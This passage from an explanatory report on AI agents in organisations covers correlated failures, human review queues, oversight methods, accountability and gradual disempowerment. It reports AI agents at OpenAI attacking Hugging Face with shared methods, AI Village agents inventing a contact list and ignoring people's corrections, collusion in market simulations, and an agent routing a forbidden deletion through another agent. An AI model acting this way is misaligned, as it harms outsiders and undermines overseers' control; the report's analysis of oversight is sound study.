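Correlation also affects how failures are spread over time. Suppose five teams each have an agent that fails on one night in ten. The department averages half a failure a night, whether or not the failures are related. But all five agents fail on the same night once in 100,000 nights if the failures are independent, and one night in ten if the agents always fail together. Measuring each agent's error rate separately would not reveal the difference.

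Giving every team the same model would prevent some teams from getting a weaker negotiator, but it increases the risk that all of them fail at once. The head could use one model for negotiation and another for checking the results. Models from two companies may still share some errors, so it would be worth measuring how often they fail on the same cases. Anthropic expects agents in ordinary use to vary more than those in its experiments, because they will have different histories and run on different models.

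### Manheim's classification

In *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, Manheim (2018) listed five ways an agent can harm its own interests because of what other agents do. Each arises because an agent's model of the world leaves out something about the others.

| Failure | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Accidental steering | The agents' combined actions have an effect that at least one did not foresee | Fishing fleets that each see only their local stock |
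| Coordination failure | Agents clash even though their goals are compatible | Scientists who spend so much effort competing for grants that less research gets done |
| Adversarial optimisation | An opponent exploits gaps in another agent's understanding | Traders who move a price to profit from others' reactions |
| Input spoofing and filtering | An opponent supplies false evidence or hides true evidence | Fake product reviews |
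| Goal co-option | An opponent takes control of a system that another agent relies on | An attacker who changes an agent's objective or training data |

One of Manheim's models of accidental steering shows why testing agents separately can fail. Each agent i chooses an amount of activity, xᵢ. Up to a threshold T, everyone benefits from the total, but beyond it everyone loses:

benefit = a + Σxᵢ if Σxᵢ ≤ T, and a − Σxᵢ if Σxᵢ > T

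Suppose a is 20, the threshold T is 10 and each agent contributes 4. One agent produces a benefit of 24 and two produce 28, but three contribute 12, which exceeds the threshold, and the benefit falls to 8. Tests with only one or two of these agents would not reveal the problem.

Manheim gives a real example in which two pricing programs on Amazon together raised the price of an ordinary biology book to tens of millions of dollars. Each program set its price by a simple rule based on the other's. Suppose one seller charges 0.99 times its rival's price and the rival charges 1.3 times the first seller's. Each full round then multiplies the price by 0.99 × 1.3 = 1.287, so a book that starts at $40 costs more than $1 million after 41 rounds. This isn't collusion, since neither seller profits from a price that nobody will pay.

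Successful collusion does not fit Manheim's definition, because the colluding agents gain and their customers lose, but the later classification by Hammond and colleagues covers it explicitly. Manheim's list is more useful for deliberate attacks, which are missing from most of the experiments above. An agent can do its job exactly as instructed and still cause harm if someone feeds it false information.

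Anthropic tested this weakness by having an AI agent make decisions, such as choosing a route, from the reports of four scouts. One scout sometimes lied, and nobody warned the agent that a source might be unreliable. The reports overlapped, so the agent could detect the lies by comparing reports. As the scout lied more often, Mythos 5 still chose correctly about 85% of the time, while the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62%.

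Manheim considered the failures known in 2018 minor and expected more serious ones as agents became more capable. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes a July 2026 incident in which AI agents being tested at OpenAI attacked the AI company Hugging Face using methods they had shared on a message board. Unplanned coordination has therefore already occurred outside simulation.

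## Can people keep control of a mixed organisation?

Human attention is scarce too, and AI agents can use it up faster than a firm can add to it. This limits how far a firm can prevent the harms described above by having a person approve everything its agents do.

### A queue for one reviewer

Suppose the head of the research department reviews the AI agents' work and gets through ten items a day on average. Items arrive at random, λ a day on average, and some take longer to review than others. In the simplest queue model, the average time in days from an item's arrival to the head's decision is

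time = 1 / (10 − λ)

| Items arriving per day | Average time to a decision | Average number of items in the queue |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.2 days | 1 |
| 8 | 0.5 days | 4 |
| 9.5 | 2 days | 19 |
| 10 or more | Grows without limit | Grows without limit |

The delay rises steeply because items arrive unevenly. If nothing arrives all morning, the head can't save those hours for a busy afternoon, and a reviewer who is almost fully booked has few spare hours to catch up. Going from 8 items a day to 9.5 adds less than a fifth to the work but makes the wait four times as long. At 12 items a day, the backlog grows by two items every day.

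A firm that copies its AI agents can easily create more work than its head can review. If the head can review ten items a day and each agent submits two, four agents wait half a day for an answer, and adding a fifth makes the queue grow without limit. Approving every action instead of every finished job takes even more time. If a job takes 20 actions, the head can supervise only half a job a day.

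The model assumes that the head's average pace never changes, but real reviewers can shorten the queue by reading less carefully, and this can happen long before anything visibly fails. Reid and colleagues warn that people who face a stream of approval requests come to trust the output too much, approve by reflex and may eventually lose the skills they need to judge it.

### When one company doubled its output

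*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines a software company whose chief technology officer set a target in June 2025 for engineers to use AI to double the number of code changes each completed within a year. The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 proposed changes from January 2024 to April 2026.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed changes per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
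| Changes that at least one person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Changes on which a human reviewer wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Changes that an AI reviewed | 19% | 84% |

He and colleagues estimate that AI multiplied a developer's output by about 1.5, after controlling for anything that affected all developers in the same month. The exact size of the effect is uncertain because developers chose when to start using AI.

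The total number of proposed changes grew 3.1-fold but the number of reviewers only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer faced about twice as many. The typical change also grew from 35 lines to 61. The company kept up mainly by sending work to automated reviewers. The median reviewer wrote comments in about three reviews a month throughout, while approvals without comment roughly doubled. AI-written changes still took about 20% longer than comparable changes to go from their first human review to being merged into the product.

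The share of proposals the company merged fell from 91% to 85%, and reversals did not become a larger share of all changes. He and colleagues treat this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but note that counting reversals misses many defects and any code that is hard to maintain. Human reviewers may have been catching few serious errors, or the errors may not have surfaced yet. The company could find out by giving a random selection of changes a full human review and comparing their faults over the next year with those of the other changes.

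This was one company with unlimited AI budgets and enthusiastic managers. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) looked at public code from 224 organisations that work on AI. People reviewed about 80% of the changes that showed no sign of AI use, and that rate held steady. For "fleet operators", whose work showed heavy signs of automation, the rate fell below 30%. Their rate was already only about 50% in early 2024, before coding agents were in use, so automation can't explain the whole gap.

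AI can also help reviewers choose what to read. In a survey for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 25% of developers used AI to decide which parts of a proposal deserved attention, and 13% used it to choose between proposals. The survey provides no evidence that AI review solves the problem of having too much to review.

### Five ways to keep authority

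Approving everything is only one way for people to keep authority over agents.

| Method | What it can catch | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Approving every action | Any mistake the reviewer can see, before it does harm | Long waits, or careless approvals |
| Approving by risk | Actions that the rules mark as serious | Wrongly sorted actions go ahead unseen |
| Controlling budgets and permissions | Anything outside the agents' limits | Some justified exceptions have to wait |
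| Sampling and audit | Faults that recur, and patterns across many actions | Harm may come first, and single errors usually escape |
| Escalating disputes | Conflicts that an agent or employee notices | Someone with authority over both sides must be available |

The evidence on having people approve every action is discouraging. In *TeamBench*, people certified almost all the AI agents' work within minutes, and in the disaster game, approval by headquarters did not lead to more rescues.

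Sorting actions by risk reduces the number that people must review. Suppose the department's agents take 40 actions a day, of which four are hard to undo. If the head reviews only those four, the average wait is 1/(10 − 4), or a sixth of a day. Reid and colleagues suggest that people review actions that are irreversible, novel or uncertain, or that affect outsiders, and leave routine, reversible ones to automatic rules. They cite no trial showing how well this works. Such sorting would probably have missed the news-ranking code that promoted misinformation, because each step looked like ordinary programming.

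Budgets and permissions need little daily attention, since a spending limit for the whole team covers fifty agents as easily as one. But an agent can still do harm within its limits. The closest experimental evidence is about priorities, which a manager can also set once in advance. They greatly improved the all-AI teams' results in the release queue.

Sampling is better at catching recurring faults than one-off faults. If the head checks two of the 36 routine actions each day, and 5% of all routine actions contain the same kind of fault, the chance of seeing at least one faulty action in 20 working days is 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or about 87%. The chance of catching a single bad action is 2/36, or about 6%. Auditors can also look for patterns that no single action reveals. In the market simulation with two AI-run firms, checking the results and applying penalties reduced severe collusion much more reliably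 than a written ban did.

The head should also audit the reviewers. Reid and colleagues recommend planting known errors among the items awaiting approval and counting how many the reviewers catch. If the reviewers catch 14 of 20, they are probably missing some real errors too.

Escalating disputes to a person adds little work while agents agree, but it can't catch a harm they agree on. Agents that match one another's prices, for example, have no dispute to report. When a dispute reaches a person, that person needs the power to stop the work, because advice may not be enough. Reid and colleagues describe a mid-2025 case from an experiment called the AI Village, in which one AI agent invented a list of 93 contacts and another created an empty file with a matching name. The four agents took the file as proof that the list existed and spent four days searching for the list, although people repeatedly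 told them it didn't exist. The search ended only when a person stepped in.

The department could combine these methods by reviewing four serious actions, two samples and one dispute a day. These seven items would wait a third of a day on average. If the load rises, Reid and colleagues suggest slowing the agents, pausing the less important ones or adding reviewers. They also recommend reserving some decisions for people so that reviewers keep their skills, though this gives up some of the time the agents would have saved.

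### Who answers for a joint decision?

Suppose Team A's leader tells an AI agent built by an outside supplier to free some storage. The laboratory's head has given all agents permission to delete files, and the agent deletes the only copy of a dataset, mistaking it for a duplicate. The leader, the laboratory and the supplier each contributed to the loss in a different way.

The leader is responsible for the instruction and for any warning they ignored. The laboratory is responsible for a permission that was too broad, and for giving the leader enough time to supervise the agent. The supplier may be responsible for a defect, depending on its contract and the law. Making the leader solely responsible would be unfair if the job involved approving hundreds of deletions an hour. It would also give the laboratory little reason to fix the permission.

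An outsider harmed by a mixed organisation will usually turn to the organisation first. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its website chatbot had misinformed about a discount, and rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. An organisation may then try to recover its losses from the AI's supplier. The European Union's revised product liability directive of 2024 treats software as a product, so some people harmed by software can claim directly from its maker.

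These rules are easiest to apply when somebody can say what went wrong. Reid and colleagues describe three obstacles to finding the cause. The records may be incomplete, the decisive step may be hard to find in them, or there may be no decisive step because many reasonable actions combined to cause the harm. Better records help with the first two. For the third, the organisation has to decide beforehand which role will be accountable for the whole process.

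### Tracing an agent's authority

An organisation can't hold anyone to account for an agent's actions if it doesn't know whose agent it was. This happens when several agents share one login, or when one agent serves many people and nobody records whom each task was for. Reid and colleagues recommend giving every running copy of an agent its own identity, its own permissions and a named owner, and recording its actions under that identity. Firms already manage employees' accounts in much the same way, so the technology exists.

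An agent's name alone doesn't show that its owner authorised an action. Suppose Team A's agent isn't allowed to delete data, so it asks the laboratory's storage agent, which is allowed, to do it. If the storage agent treats any request from a colleague as permission, Team A's agent can get data deleted even though nobody gave it that power. Security engineers call this the "confused deputy" problem. To prevent it, the storage agent should check before each deletion that someone with the right authority has approved the request.

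Agents can also start other agents, which may keep running after the first one stops. Each new agent should get an expiry time and only the permissions its task requires, and it should stop when its parent does. These measures extend formal roles and norms to agents that exist for only an hour. People can use them to see who allowed what, but not whether the decision was good.

### Across organisational boundaries

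A laboratory can stop its own AI agents but not a supplier's. Reid and colleagues divide deployments into three tiers by the rules that all the interacting agents share.

| Tier | Example for the laboratory | Who can act when something goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| One organisation governs every agent | Two teams' agents share a scheduler | The laboratory |
| Several organisations accept common rules | Its agent buys samples on a shared platform | Each member for its own agents; the platform for the common rules |
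| No common authority | Its agent deals with unknown agents on the internet | The laboratory for its own agent; beyond that, only voluntary joint action |

In the middle tier, the platform can require every agent to have an identity and an owner, and can keep a record that all members accept. In the last tier, the laboratory should treat an unknown agent's claims as unproven and limit how much the laboratory itself can lose in each deal. An organisation moves between tiers by choosing where to deploy its agents, so it can stay out of a tier it isn't ready to govern.

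The framework is a selection of possible measures. Firms still rarely connect their agents on purpose, so there is little practical experience of how the measures work between firms.

Some harms may arise even if every organisation controls its own agents well. Help Net Security's *When AI agents interact, risk can emerge without warning* reports on a study by Germany's Fraunhofer Institute for Open Communication Systems, which treats risk as a property of the whole system. The researchers developed Agentology, a graphical notation for showing how information passes between agents, people and their surroundings, and how feedback changes their behaviour. In one of their scenarios, separate AI assessments of welfare applicants feed into one another until they form a lasting score that affects who gets help, without anyone having to decide to create it. The scenario doesn't show how likely such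 a harm is, but a diagram like this could help agencies spot the loop before they connect their systems.

*Who governs the swarm?* (Baronchelli, 2026) describes an experiment that gives some support to this view. Baronchelli and his colleagues rewarded AI agents for choosing the same name as a partner. The groups settled on shared names. Sometimes a group strongly preferred a name that no agent favoured when tested alone, so inspecting every agent separately would have missed the preference.

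Baronchelli argues that the same problem affects bargaining. A person who authorises an AI agent to make a deal is bound by it, but nobody authorises the going prices and standard terms that emerge from thousands of deals. He suggests dividing powers between several institutions, as markets do, and asks whether a person who is harmed can reach someone with the authority to put it right. In the welfare scenario, each agency could correct its own assessment, but an applicant would need a body that could correct the score.

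### Could people lose influence gradually?

So far we have assumed that organisations want to keep people in charge. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that competition could weaken that desire, even if AI improves slowly and no AI system tries to seize power.

They argue that economies and governments serve people partly because firms need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers and soldiers. In the United States, about 60% of national income has gone to labour for over a century, and most of what the economy produces goes to consumers. If AI replaced most human work, people would lose wages, and with them much of their bargaining power as workers and customers. Firms could then use their growing wealth to influence politics and culture, which would make the change harder to reverse.

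A laboratory whose review queue takes two days for each approval may lose customers to a rival whose queue takes a minute, even if both would prefer careful review. Kulveit and colleagues expect firms with strict human oversight to fall behind, and in the competition model some AI-only firms displace human firms altogether. But oversight also prevents damaging mistakes, so the competitive pressure to loosen it depends on how often agents fail and who bears the losses.

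People may also lose influence when their firm records what they know. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, argue that AI can change who is best placed to make decisions, partly by turning unwritten local knowledge into a form that others can use. For example, if only a team leader knows that an instrument has been changed, the head of the laboratory has to consult them. Once the laboratory reliably records such changes, the head can decide without the team leader.

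*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of notes its author calls very rough, challenges the conclusion that everyone would lose power. If wages disappeared, income would still go to the people who own capital, and governments could tax anything AI systems earned. The few people who run leading states and AI companies would have strong reasons to coordinate before they lost control, and honest AI advisers could warn them. On this view, the more likely outcomes are that a few people become extremely powerful or that AI systems pursue the wrong goals. The notes also argue that handing decisions to AI could be good for people if AI served their interests better than they do themselves.

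This is a strong objection to the claim that all of humanity would lose power, but it gives little reassurance to an employee with no capital. The notes accept that most people could lose influence in this way. Owning capital doesn't guarantee control either, since a shareholder can collect dividends without understanding or directing what the firm does.

The notes also argue that a gradual problem leaves time to respond, but that depends on whether organisations keep the means to do so. Managers at the software company could still order more human review, but if the number of changes stayed the same, they would need about twice as many reviewers to restore each reviewer's earlier workload. If the company stopped training reviewers, changing course would take even longer.

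Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios include feedback that worsens the loss of influence but leave out feedback that would slow it. He argues that people notice what is happening to them, form movements and change laws, so the path could branch or reverse. He also thinks conflict over AI's expected arrival might cause the greatest disruption. His historical examples show that people can redirect a technology, but in most of them employers and states still needed human workers and soldiers. If Kulveit and colleagues are right that this need gives people much of their power, employees will find it easiest to win lasting rights over how their firms use AI while those firms still depend on them.
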